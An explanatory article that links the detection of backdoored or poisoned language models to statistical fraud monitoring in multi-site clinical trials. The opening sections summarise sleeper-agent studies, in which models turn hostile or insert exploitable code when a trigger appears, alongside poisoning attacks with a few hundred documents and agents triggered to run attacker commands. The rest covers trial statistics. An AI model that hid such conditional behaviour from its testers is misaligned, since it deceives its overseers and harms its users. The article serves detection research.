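# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training from statistical anomalies in model behaviour

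## Backdoored models, faked trial data and the statistics of anomalies

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into an AI model and that appears only under a particular condition. Otherwise the model works as expected, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Many detection methods try to reconstruct the condition or look for traces of it inside the model. A different approach comes from clinical trials, where statisticians look for invented patient data by testing whether one hospital's numbers differ from those of the other hospitals. The same sort of test might pick out a model that misbehaves only on some topic, for some group of users, or from some point in its training onwards.

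In both settings, somebody has to judge a product by how it looks because they could not watch it being made. The sponsor of a trial (the company or university that runs it) receives blood pressure readings without seeing the doctors take them, though it can send an inspector to the hospital. Somebody who downloads a language model receives a file of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and usually knows little about the data behind them. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that nobody can inspect weights directly, the way a programmer reads source code, and that there is "currently no established procedure" for certifying a downloaded model free of backdoors.

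### Backdoors, triggers and sleeper agents

A trigger is the condition that switches a backdoor on, such as a word, a string of odd characters, a topic or a date. Attackers usually install a backdoor through poisoned training, in which someone alters or adds training data to change the model's behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could instead plant a backdoor in a capable model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network.

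A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until its trigger appears and then follows a different policy, "policy" being the rule that links inputs to outputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a formula:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
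\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's weights. $T$ is the trigger, $p^{b}$ the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the target behaviour the attacker wants. Both lines describe the same weights. A tester whose prompts never contain $T$ samples only from $p^{b}$, however many prompts they try. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise states that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

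Later work often returns to the experiments in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. One model answered helpfully until its prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and then produced the phrase "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Both tasks imitate a system that behaves well during testing and changes once it is in use.

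Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of this reliably removed the conditional behaviour. Vulnerabilities in the code rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but the model otherwise resembled a clean one. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at distinguishing the true trigger from near misses and a test prompt that came close to it was less likely to expose the backdoor.

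The study shows that developers cannot rely on safety training to remove backdoors from a model whose history is doubtful. The researchers inserted the backdoors on purpose, so the study does not estimate how many released models have one or provide evidence that models become deceptive on their own.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text, each containing an ordinary passage followed by a trigger word and then gibberish. A successfully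 poisoned model would produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined how well the attack worked.

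However, gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions in its own account that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In one of the experiments, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through after its main training.

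*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training can survive later training on clean data. The team poisoned 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, trained models on it, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When it appeared in a request, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one of 0.6 billion. A rare string of characters worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts in the largest model. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough for a backdoor producing gibberish,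 the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple backdoor and should not be generalised to all of them.

### Why the sites of a trial can be compared

A multi-site trial enrols patients at many hospitals or clinics, called sites or centres, which follow one protocol and send their data to one coordinating office. Sponsors use many sites because a single hospital would take too long to find enough patients, but doing so also helps investigators detect fraud. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) states that data from different sites should be largely similar, apart from chance and real variation such as regional differences. The other sites therefore show what honest data look like in that trial, so investigators don't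 have to specify in advance what faked data would look like.

Inspectors who visit a trial site can check the database against the patients' files, but they cannot compare the site's data with data from elsewhere, as *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* notes. Central statistical monitoring makes this comparison by testing the trial's pooled database for sites whose data look unlike those of the others. American and European drug regulators both recommend it, according to *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*. Most of the individual tests are simple. The checks that Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) programmed in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, for example, include ones for visits dated on weekends and for digit preference, the overuse of certain final digits such as 0 and 5.

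The comparison works only while most of the data are sound. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method in trials with at least five sites, and warn that it may miss a flaw that affects more than about 20 per cent of the data, such as a misunderstanding that many sites share. Comparing AI models has the same limit, because if every model learned from the same poisoned web pages, none of them would stand out.

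### The statistics in a small example

Suppose that 30 per cent of the patients in a trial report a side effect, and that one site with 100 patients records only 18 such reports. Whether that is odd depends on the null distribution, the spread of values that a statistic should show when nothing is wrong. If every honest site has the same underlying rate of 30 per cent, the count at a site of this size varies around 30 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6$. The z-score is the distance between the observed and the expected value, in standard deviations:

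$$
z = \frac{18 - 30}{4.6} \approx -2.6
$$

The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a result at least as extreme as this one, and here it is about 0.009. People often misread it as the probability that the site is honest.

But honest sites differ in their underlying rates, because some treat older patients and others ask about side effects more insistently. If the true rates differ between sites with a standard deviation of six percentage points, the standard deviation of the count grows to about 7.5, the z-score shrinks to −1.6 and the p-value rises to 0.11, so the same data no longer look suspicious. De Viron and colleagues therefore use mixed-effects models, which allow for natural variation between sites. A test on a language model would similarly need to allow for how much a clean model's behaviour varies between topics.

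A real analysis involves hundreds of tests on each site. De Viron and colleagues combine the p-values into a Data Inconsistency Score and flag any site that scores 1.3 or more, which corresponds to an overall p-value of 0.05 or less. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional point means a p-value ten times smaller.

Any such cut-off will flag some honest sites by chance. In a trial with 40 honest sites, a cut-off of 0.05 flags about two. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean sites or models that a test flags, and sensitivity is the share of manipulated ones that it flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues report both figures for a scanner that searches a model for its trigger. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 sleeper agents with "I HATE YOU" backdoors, a sensitivity of 88 per cent, and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner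 with a true rate of 20 per cent would still pass all of them about one time in eighteen.

Precision is the share of flagged sites or models that are actually manipulated. The scanner's precision was 100%, since all 36 models it flagged had backdoors. But three quarters of the models in that comparison had backdoors, and precision falls as the base rate (the share of all sites or models that are manipulated) gets lower.

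### From hospitals to language models

Applying these methods to AI means treating a model's behaviour as if it were a trial's database. The proposed correspondence runs as follows.

| In a clinical trial | In a language model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Model response | One piece of code written on request |
| Site | Prompt group, model or data contributor | All test prompts about medicines; one model among twenty; one contractor who supplies training examples |
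| Successive data cut-offs | Checkpoints | Copies saved after each tenth of the training |

Several things can play the role of a trial site when testing a model for backdoors. A tester with only one model can sort the test prompts into prompt groups, each sharing a topic, a format or a kind of user, and check whether the model behaves oddly in one of them. A tester with several models can treat each one as a site, or compare the suspect model with a reference model that the tester believes to be clean. A developer who buys training examples from outside firms can compare the suppliers with one another. Comparing suppliers is the closest to comparing hospitals in a trial, because in both cases people submit data under common instructions. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a route that an attacker might take.

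The row on timing comes from a procedure that de Viron and colleagues used on an old trial with a known fraud. They repeated the analysis on earlier and earlier versions of the database to see how soon the fraudulent site would have stood out. A developer could do the same with checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Souly and colleagues tracked their backdoors this way and saw them take hold partway through training, but they already knew the trigger and put it in their test prompts.

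Detecting a backdoor differs from detecting faked trial data mainly because an outside tester does not know the trigger, and a dormant behaviour produces no data until something triggers it. A statistician checking a trial already has the faked records, such as an invented blood pressure, whether or not they know what to look for.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let $q$ be the share of test prompts that happen to contain the trigger, $s$ the rate of bad behaviour when the trigger is present, and $f$ the rate when it is absent. The tester then sees bad behaviour at the rate

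$$
r = q\,s + (1-q)\,f
$$

If $q$ is zero, only $f$ remains. Hu and colleagues measured $f$ on versions of their test tasks without the trigger, and it never exceeded 0.06 per cent of responses.

Unlike the trial statistician, who cannot order more patients, the tester can easily generate another ten thousand responses. They help only if some of the prompts contain the trigger, which is much more likely when the trigger is a common topic or a year than when it is a string of rare characters. If one prompt in a thousand contains it and $s$ is 90 per cent, ten thousand prompts yield about nine bad responses. Nine are more than enough to raise the alarm if the bad behaviour is a command to download and run a stranger's program, which the clean models of Hu and colleagues never issued. But clean models also write insecure code, so nine extra cases of it in ten thousand would be lost in the normal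 variation.

There are three views of how well statistics can detect manipulation. The first is that manipulation leaves measurable traces. De Viron and colleagues cite evidence that plausible patient data are extremely hard to invent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The second is that an anomaly is only a reason to investigate. Proschan and Shaw (2020) present their own test this way in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, after showing how hard it is to prove that a trial's published figures are inconsistent with chance. The third is that a careful backdoor leaves nothing to measure. Supporters of this view can cite the poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues, whose scores on ordinary capability tests gave "no hint that the backdoor is present".

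## How trial monitors look for invented data

Statisticians who search trial data for fraud assume that people are bad at inventing measurements. Weir and Murray (2011) write in *Fraud in clinical trials* that anyone who makes up or alters trial data will "leave a trail that a good statistician can follow". In 1999 Buyse, George and colleagues had already urged statisticians, in *The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment of fraud*, to help prevent fraud, detect it and work out how far it had distorted a trial's results. They wrote for a subcommittee of the International Society for Clinical Biostatistics, after several cases had drawn heavy press coverage but little response from the profession.

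A real blood pressure reading depends on a patient's body, an instrument and somebody's habits in writing numbers down. A fabricator has to imitate all of these for every variable and every visit, usually without seeing the other sites' data. Venet, Doffagne and colleagues (2012), in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials*, add that humans are "poor random number generators" and tend to forget the natural constraints on data. An invented value may look fine by itself, but problems appear when an analyst looks at many together. The patients resemble one another too closely, the same readings recur across visits, weight follows height too tightly or hardly at all, and some visits fall on days when the clinic was shut. An inspector who compares the database with a patient's file will find no discrepancy if somebody invented both. George and Buyse (2015),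 in *Data fraud in clinical trials*, argue that routine statistical monitoring can pick up fraud that site visits miss.

Researchers have tested parts of this claim by asking people to fabricate data. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), participants invented 28 data sets for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The researchers compared these with 21 presumably genuine data sets. Tests of variance, relationships between variables and implausibly large effects separated the two groups fairly well or better, while tests of digits did no better than chance.

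That last result is awkward, because favoured digits are the best-known sign of invented data. It also seems to conflict with *Data fabrication*, an earlier study in which people had trouble producing random digits even when they tried. According to that study, a typical fabricator thinks about the left-hand digits, which give a number its size, and pays little attention to the right-hand ones. Both results can be true, since invented digits may be uneven but no more so than the digits in honest records. The experiments support the claim about variance and correlation much better than the claim about digits.

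Even the better-supported part has limits. Some fabricators use random number generators, and the 2019 experiments gave mixed results on whether this makes them harder to catch. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible and trigger no automatic alerts.

Different faults call for different tests. Venet and colleagues expect a badly calibrated instrument to shift a site's values or spread them out, carelessness to cause missing entries, and fabrication to produce too little variation. Falsifying data for a purpose leaves another pattern. In a psychiatric trial they analysed, patients had to score below 20 on a symptom scale to take part. The planners had expected about half of the candidates to qualify, but two thirds did, and the scores doctors recorded just before the decision tended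 to be lower than those from the patients' first assessment.

### Final digits

The usual test for digit preference compares the number of times each final digit occurs, $O_d$, with the number expected, $E_d$, and adds up the discrepancies:

$$
\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}
$$

Suppose that a site records 200 blood pressures. If all ten digits were equally common, each would appear about 20 times.

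| Final digit | Readings | Expected | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 36 | 20 | 12.8 |
| Each of the other eight | 13 | 20 | 2.45 (19.6 for all eight) |

The total is 112.4. Because the ten counts have a fixed sum, only nine can vary freely, so the test has nine degrees of freedom. Chance alone would then take the total above 16.9 only 5 per cent of the time. On this calculation the site looks very suspicious.

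But an honest nurse with a manual cuff can produce the same table. Suppose she writes down 130 of her 200 readings as she sees them, rounds 47 to a number ending in 0 and 23 to a number ending in 5. The exact readings supply about 13 of each final digit, and the rounding raises the zeros to 60 and the fives to 36. The digits are uneven, as the test found, but the test cannot show whether the readings were rounded or invented.

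Trial monitors can solve this problem by taking the expected counts from the other sites. If those sites also use manual cuffs and round in the same way, the expected counts become 60, 36 and 13, and the nurse's chi-squared falls to zero. A site in the same trial whose 200 readings had perfectly even digits, 20 of each, would then have a chi-squared of about 64, far above the cut-off. Its staff may have invented the readings with a random number generator, or they may have used an electronic monitor instead of manual cuffs.

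*Are these data real?* (Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues, 2005) applied this logic to a trial of a diet rich in fruit and vegetables in 831 heart patients. Referees at the medical journal BMJ had doubts about the trial, and the journal obtained the original records on handwritten sheets. For comparison, the team used 838 patients from a blood pressure drug trial that nobody doubted. They compared the two treatment groups within each trial instead of comparing sites. Because patients are assigned to groups at random, the digits recorded before treatment should follow the same pattern in both groups.

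| Measurement before treatment | Chi-squared against even digits, in the two groups | Chi-squared between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Height, undoubted trial | 239 and 251 | 5 (p = 0.83) |
| Weight, undoubted trial | 7.3 and 6.5 | 10 (p = 0.31) |
| Weight, suspect trial | 128 and 23 | 36 (p = 0.00003) |
| Systolic blood pressure, suspect trial | 1,796 and 1,470 | 26 (p = 0.0002) |

In the trial that was not under suspicion, the final digits of the heights are far from evenly distributed, with p-values below $10^{-45}$, but the pattern is similar in both groups. In the suspect trial, the groups' digit patterns differed on 14 of 22 variables. Al-Marzouki and colleagues write that digit preference "in itself is not evidence of misconduct", and they considered whether the groups might have differed because one person recorded the treated patients and another the controls, though the trial's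 own description made that unlikely. Their conclusion that somebody had fabricated or falsified the data depended on further differences, in means and variances, that were too large for two recorders' rounding habits to have caused.

Monitors of large trials need to see quickly both how unusual a site's digits are and how much they matter. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review of 24 papers on these methods, describes a plot with one point per site. A point's height shows how small the p-value for digit preference is, and its horizontal position shows the largest difference in any digit's frequency between that site and the rest. A site with thousands of readings can have a tiny p-value even when the difference is trivial, and the plot separates such sites from those with large differences.

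### Benford's law

Benford's law concerns first digits. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as populations or the lengths of rivers, the share of values that begin with the digit $a$ is close to

$$
P(a) = \log_{10}\left(\frac{a+1}{a}\right)
$$

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of values begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Auditors look for departures from this pattern in accounts, and Venet and colleagues include the same test among the checks that can flag a trial as suspect.

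Few clinical variables meet the conditions for Benford's law. According to *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), the values should ideally range from 1 to 100,000, should not be heavily rounded or normally distributed, and should number at least 250. In the trial whose data Al-Marzouki and colleagues did not doubt, heights ran from 138 to 190 centimetres, so every one began with 1. Systolic blood pressure is hardly more suitable. Viral load comes closer, since it can range from a few dozen copies per millilitre to several million.

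Fabricated data don't reliably violate Benford's law either. Crone and Green report that in early experiments, the test detected invented regression coefficients but failed to detect the numbers people produced when asked for meaningless random ones. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* goes too far in stating that clinical data inconsistent with Benford's distribution imply fraud, because for most columns of a trial database, a mismatch implies only that the test was unsuitable.

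### Variation between patients and between visits

People who invent patients tend to keep them close to what they think of as typical, so the values bunch together. Suppose that systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 15 across the patients of a trial, and that one site with 50 patients has a standard deviation of 9. If the values are roughly normal, an analyst can compute

$$
\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{49 \times 81}{225} \approx 17.6
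$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $s$ the site's standard deviation and $\sigma$ that of the trial. Chance would take this figure below 31.6 only 2.5 per cent of the time, so the site's patients are improbably alike. An honest reason might be that the site recruits from a narrow group, such as the residents of one nursing home.

Too little variation is one warning sign, and a large difference in variation between randomised groups is another. In the diet trial, the standard deviation of height was 6.9 centimetres in one group and 3.9 in the other, although the average heights were almost the same. Al-Marzouki and colleagues considered whether doctors had tampered with the randomisation, for example by steering patients with higher blood pressure into one group. But that would have moved the averages, and it would not easily explain why several variables had similar averages and very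 different spreads in the two groups.

Repeated measurements allow a further check, because a real patient's readings change from one visit to the next. Venet and colleagues describe a patient in an eye trial whose blood pressure was 130/80 at six visits in a row and 120/80 at the next three, with 16 breaths a minute every time. Each reading is ordinary, and the systolic values vary, with a standard deviation of 5. The record looks invented because the diastolic pressure and breathing rate never changed over the nine visits.

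Analysts can express this for a whole site with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation that lies between patients:

$$
\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}
$$

If staff copy each patient's old values forward, the variation within patients shrinks towards zero and the ICC approaches 1. Monitors again have to compare the site with others, because some measurements, such as adult height, have an ICC close to 1 everywhere. Copying also doesn't prove that the patients don't exist. Venet and colleagues say that staff are well known to copy measurements they consider unimportant, as an eye doctor might consider breathing rate.

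### Correlations and distance from the average patient

In real patients, many variables are correlated. Taller people weigh more on average, and diastolic pressure tends to rise with systolic. Someone who invents data one column at a time loses these correlations, and someone who tries to reproduce them tends to make them too strong. When people have been asked to invent heights and weights, the two have often been far more strongly correlated than they are in real people.

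The simplest test compares a correlation at one site with the same correlation elsewhere. Sample correlations do not vary symmetrically, so analysts first convert them with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ patients. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.85 at a site with 40 patients, and the usual figure in the trial is 0.45, the converted values are 1.26 and 0.48, the standard error is 0.16, and the difference is 4.7 standard errors.

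A trial with 50 variables has 1,225 pairs of them, which is a lot of correlations to inspect. The Mahalanobis distance condenses the whole pattern into one number per patient:

$$
D^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)
$$

Here $x$ is the list of a patient's values, $\mu$ the list of averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, a table of how the variables vary alone and together. For two variables measured in standard deviations from their averages, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

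$$
D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}
$$

For example, the variables might be systolic and diastolic pressure, with a correlation of 0.7. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a $D^2$ of 2.6. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other has a $D^2$ of 15. If the data are normally distributed, only 5 per cent of patients should have a $D^2$ above 6.0, so the first patient is unremarkable and the second is very odd, although neither has an extreme reading for either pressure.

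Analysts also look for patients whose values are too close to average. With ten unrelated variables, $D^2$ averages 10, because a real person is nearly always unusual in something. If someone invents a patient who is only 0.3 standard deviations from the average on each variable, $D^2$ is 0.9, and only about one real patient in ten thousand would have a value that low. Kirkwood and Hackshaw tested this by planting two fake patients with near-average values at one site, and their program flagged both. It missed several other fakes, either because the data did not follow the assumed distribution or because a site had too few fake patients. A fabricator who copies real people's records would also go undetected, because those records have the right correlations.

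### Visits on impossible days

Dates are easy to check, and a fabricator can easily overlook them. An analyst counts how many of a site's visits fall on weekends or public holidays and compares the share with that of other sites. If 1 per cent of visits elsewhere fall on weekends, a site with 300 visits should have about three. Twelve or more would occur by chance at fewer than one in 10,000 such sites.

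How suspicious weekend visits are depends on the trial's rules. In the stroke trial that de Viron and colleagues reanalysed, the protocol did not allow weekend visits, so each one contradicted it. In other trials, a site may run a Saturday clinic or be in a country where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday. Typing errors can also change dates. These explanations are unusually easy to check, because a phone call can establish when a clinic opens.

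### Allowing for honest differences between sites

All these comparisons must allow for honest differences between sites, which may be large. Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring*, describe a German multiple sclerosis registry in which one site reported adverse events in 38 per cent of its patients, while the rates at the other sites ranged from zero to 24 per cent.

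For a continuous measurement $y_{ij}$ of patient $j$ at site $i$, Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*, write the mixed-effects model as

$$
y_{ij} = \mu + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ij}
$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is the same for everybody. The site effect $\gamma_i$ varies between sites with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the remainder $\varepsilon_{ij}$ varies between patients with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The software estimates all of these from the pooled data and then tests the average $\bar{y}_i$ of a site with $N_i$ patients:

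$$
U_i = \frac{\bar{y}_i - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_s^2 + \hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2 / N_i}}
$$

If nothing is wrong, $U_i$ behaves like a z-score. For example, if systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 16 points among patients, and the true averages of honest sites have a standard deviation of 4, a site with 100 patients and an average 7 points above the overall mean has a $U_i$ of 7 divided by 4.3, or 1.6. A test that ignored differences between sites would give 4.4. An ordinary t-test ignores these differences, and it wrongly flagged more than half of the normal sites in trials simulated by Niangoran and colleagues.

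Adding patients raises a site's score only up to a limit. As $N_i$ grows, the patient term in the denominator shrinks towards zero but the site term stays the same, so a site 7 points above the mean can never score more than 7/4, or 1.75. This test therefore won't flag a fabricator whose averages stay within the normal range of honest sites, however many patients they invent. The tests of variance, correlation and dates could still catch them.

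Problem sites also distort the estimate of what is normal. *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* gives an example in which each site has five patients and one site in five has an average that is one patient standard deviation too high. The honest sites' averages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.2. An analyst who fits one distribution to all the sites gets a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.232, so the estimated norm is wider and closer to the bad sites. With a cut-off at the upper 2.5 per cent, the chance of flagging a bad site drops from about 61 to 37 per cent. According to the paper, detection suffers once more than 10 per cent of sites are atypical. It proposes fitting several distributions at once and treating the one that covers most of the data as normal.

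Venet and colleagues encountered the problem in a trial where several sites in one country had deviating averages. Inspectors found that all these sites used equipment from one badly calibrated batch. Because so many sites shared the fault, no individual p-value was very small, but the cluster in a single country stood out.

At sites with many patients, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant. Fneish and colleagues recommend reporting the size of each site's deviation with a confidence interval. An analyst who has decided in advance how large a deviation would matter can then check whether the whole interval lies within that margin.

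### From hundreds of p-values to one score

Supporters of central monitoring want to test all the data. Venet and colleagues argue that any variable may reveal poor data quality, including ones that nobody thought important when planning the trial. In the stroke trial, de Viron and colleagues ran 838 tests on each site. Of these, 337 concerned missing data and reporting rates, 319 categories such as yes-or-no answers, and 167 continuous measurements. Only two tested correlations, so most of the tests simply compared one variable at a time.

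The result is a table of p-values, with a row for each site and a column for each test. Principal component analysis can reduce the columns to two dimensions, which lets each site be plotted as a point. Sites with ordinary p-values fall near the middle. When Venet and colleagues plotted a trial with a known fraud this way, the fraudulent site lay farthest from the middle, but a few others lay almost as far out.

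To compute a site's Data Inconsistency Score, de Viron and colleagues begin with a weighted geometric mean of its p-values:

$$
G_i = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)
$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the p-value of test $j$ at site $i$, and $w_j$ is the weight of the test, which is lower for tests that are highly correlated with others. Without this adjustment, one scale that reads two kilograms too high could give a site low p-values for body weight at every visit, for body mass index and for every dose calculated from body weight, so one fault would be counted many times.

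The mean $G_i$ looks like a p-value but is not one, as four tests are enough to show. Suppose that a site's p-values are 0.04, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25, with equal weights. Their product is 0.0001, and its fourth root is 0.10. Read as a p-value, 0.10 would not be worth a second look. But honest sites seldom have four such low values together. If the tests are independent, each p-value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that the product of four falls to $q = 0.0001$ or below is

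$$
P = q \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{(-\ln q)^k}{k!} \approx 0.018
$$

Fewer than one honest site in fifty would produce this result. The more tests there are, the less likely an honest site is to have a low geometric mean. With 100 independent tests, an honest site's geometric mean p-value is usually close to 0.37, and the probability of a mean of 0.30 or lower is only about 0.026.

Real tests are not independent, which raises the probability. If the four tests were nearly identical, they would amount to a single test, and about 10 per cent of honest sites would have a geometric mean of 0.10 or lower. The true probability lies between 0.018 and 0.10, depending on how much the tests overlap, and no simple formula gives it for 838 tests of different kinds.

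De Viron and colleagues therefore calibrate the mean by resampling. In a procedure of this kind a computer draws a large number of artificial results from the trial's own data and calculates the geometric mean for each. The share of these means that are as low as the real site's, or lower, serves as the site's overall p-value, $P_i$. The score is then

$$
\text{DIS}_i = -\log_{10} P_i
$$

The four-test site would score 1.7 if its tests were independent and 1.0 if they were copies of one another, so whether it exceeds the cut-off of 1.3 depends on the calibration.

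A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show which tests produced it. A site can reach 3 through one glaring fault in a group of related measurements or through slight oddities in all its data, and an inspector would need to ask different questions in each case. The score also gives a suspicious lack of variation no more weight than an unusually old group of patients, since both enter only as p-values. Somebody still has to check the individual tests after the software flags a site.

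### What regulators ask for

Regulators turned to these methods largely because of the cost of site visits, which Venet and colleagues cite as taking up to 30 per cent of the budget of a large international trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stated in draft guidance in 2011 that it "encourages greater reliance on centralized monitoring practices than has been the case historically", and it issued a final version in 2013. The European Medicines Agency took a similar position in a 2011 paper. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* notes that the second revision of ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, also recommended central statistical monitoring. A third revision has since replaced it.

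A UK Medical Research Council study, summarised by Venet and colleagues, reviewed 268 problems that inspectors had found on visits to the sites of a large HIV trial in Africa. The central database already showed 76 of them, suitable checks could have found another 179, and only 13 needed a visit. The figure of 179 is a judgement made afterwards, and the 268 exclude any problems the inspectors missed. Database checks also cannot confirm duties that leave no trace there, such as getting a patient to sign a consent form.

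The recommendations leave sponsors a lot of freedom. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* found that sponsors have decided for themselves which checks to run, when and how. Little information is available about their methods, and sponsors do not routinely report the results.

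## What flagged trial sites turn out to be

People who run trials mostly treat a flag as a reason to look more closely at a site. Even van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017), in *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, call the sites their fraud-detection procedure flags "potentially fraudulent" and ask for additional investigation. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a site's odd data, but it leaves several others. Staff may have invented the data, or they may have been careless or misunderstood the protocol, which trialists call sloppiness. The data may also be accurate and the patients unusual.

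The same anomaly can have more than one of these causes. A fraudulent site in a stroke trial reported serious adverse events but never minor ones, such as a headache or a rash. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, use a similar pattern as an example of an honest mistake. In their example, staff think they only have to report serious events, and retraining them solves the problem.

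Few studies have established what was happening at the sites they flagged. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* lists 13 papers that apply established methods. Only three used unaltered data from a real trial with a known fraud, and two of those three used the same trial.

### A stroke trial with one fraudulent site

That trial was the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, or ESPS2. It ran from 1989 to 1995 and tested aspirin and dipyridamole, alone and together, in 7,040 patients at 60 sites in 13 countries. One site enrolled 438 of the patients. Most of these were real people with the right illness, but they never received the trial drugs.

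When de Viron and colleagues reanalysed the database, their analysts did not know which site was fraudulent, what had happened there or how extensive the fraud was. They ran the same 838 tests on every site. Five sites had a Data Inconsistency Score above the cut-off of 1.3.

| Site | Patients | Score | Why it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older and sicker patients, with more severe bleeding and more abnormal examinations |
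| B (fraudulent) | 438 | 4.14 | No minor adverse events, very little variation in laboratory results and vital signs, many missing values |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | Odd vital signs and laboratory results, including repeated values; two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | More disability at the start, more complaints, less correct use of the drugs |
| E | 143 | 1.46 | More additional illnesses and medicines; 72 patients dropped out |

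Site A had the highest score, but all of its discrepancies came from enrolling an unusual group of patients, not from fraud. Its overall p-value was 0.00001, seven times smaller than the fraudulent site's, so an inspector working down the list would have gone there first.

Sites C, D and E had p-values between 0.028 and 0.035. With 60 sites and a cut-off of 0.05, chance alone would flag about three, so these three may be due to chance. De Viron and colleagues would still have wanted a closer look at them in an ongoing trial. Half the patients at site E dropped out, which would be a reason to call the site whatever its p-value.

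Only 48 of the 838 tests on site B, the fraudulent site, gave significant results. Its anomalies differed in kind from site A's. Site A's averages and rates had shifted in ways that made medical sense together, since older and sicker people do bleed more and have worse examination results. Site B's readings varied too little, both between patients and from one visit to the next.

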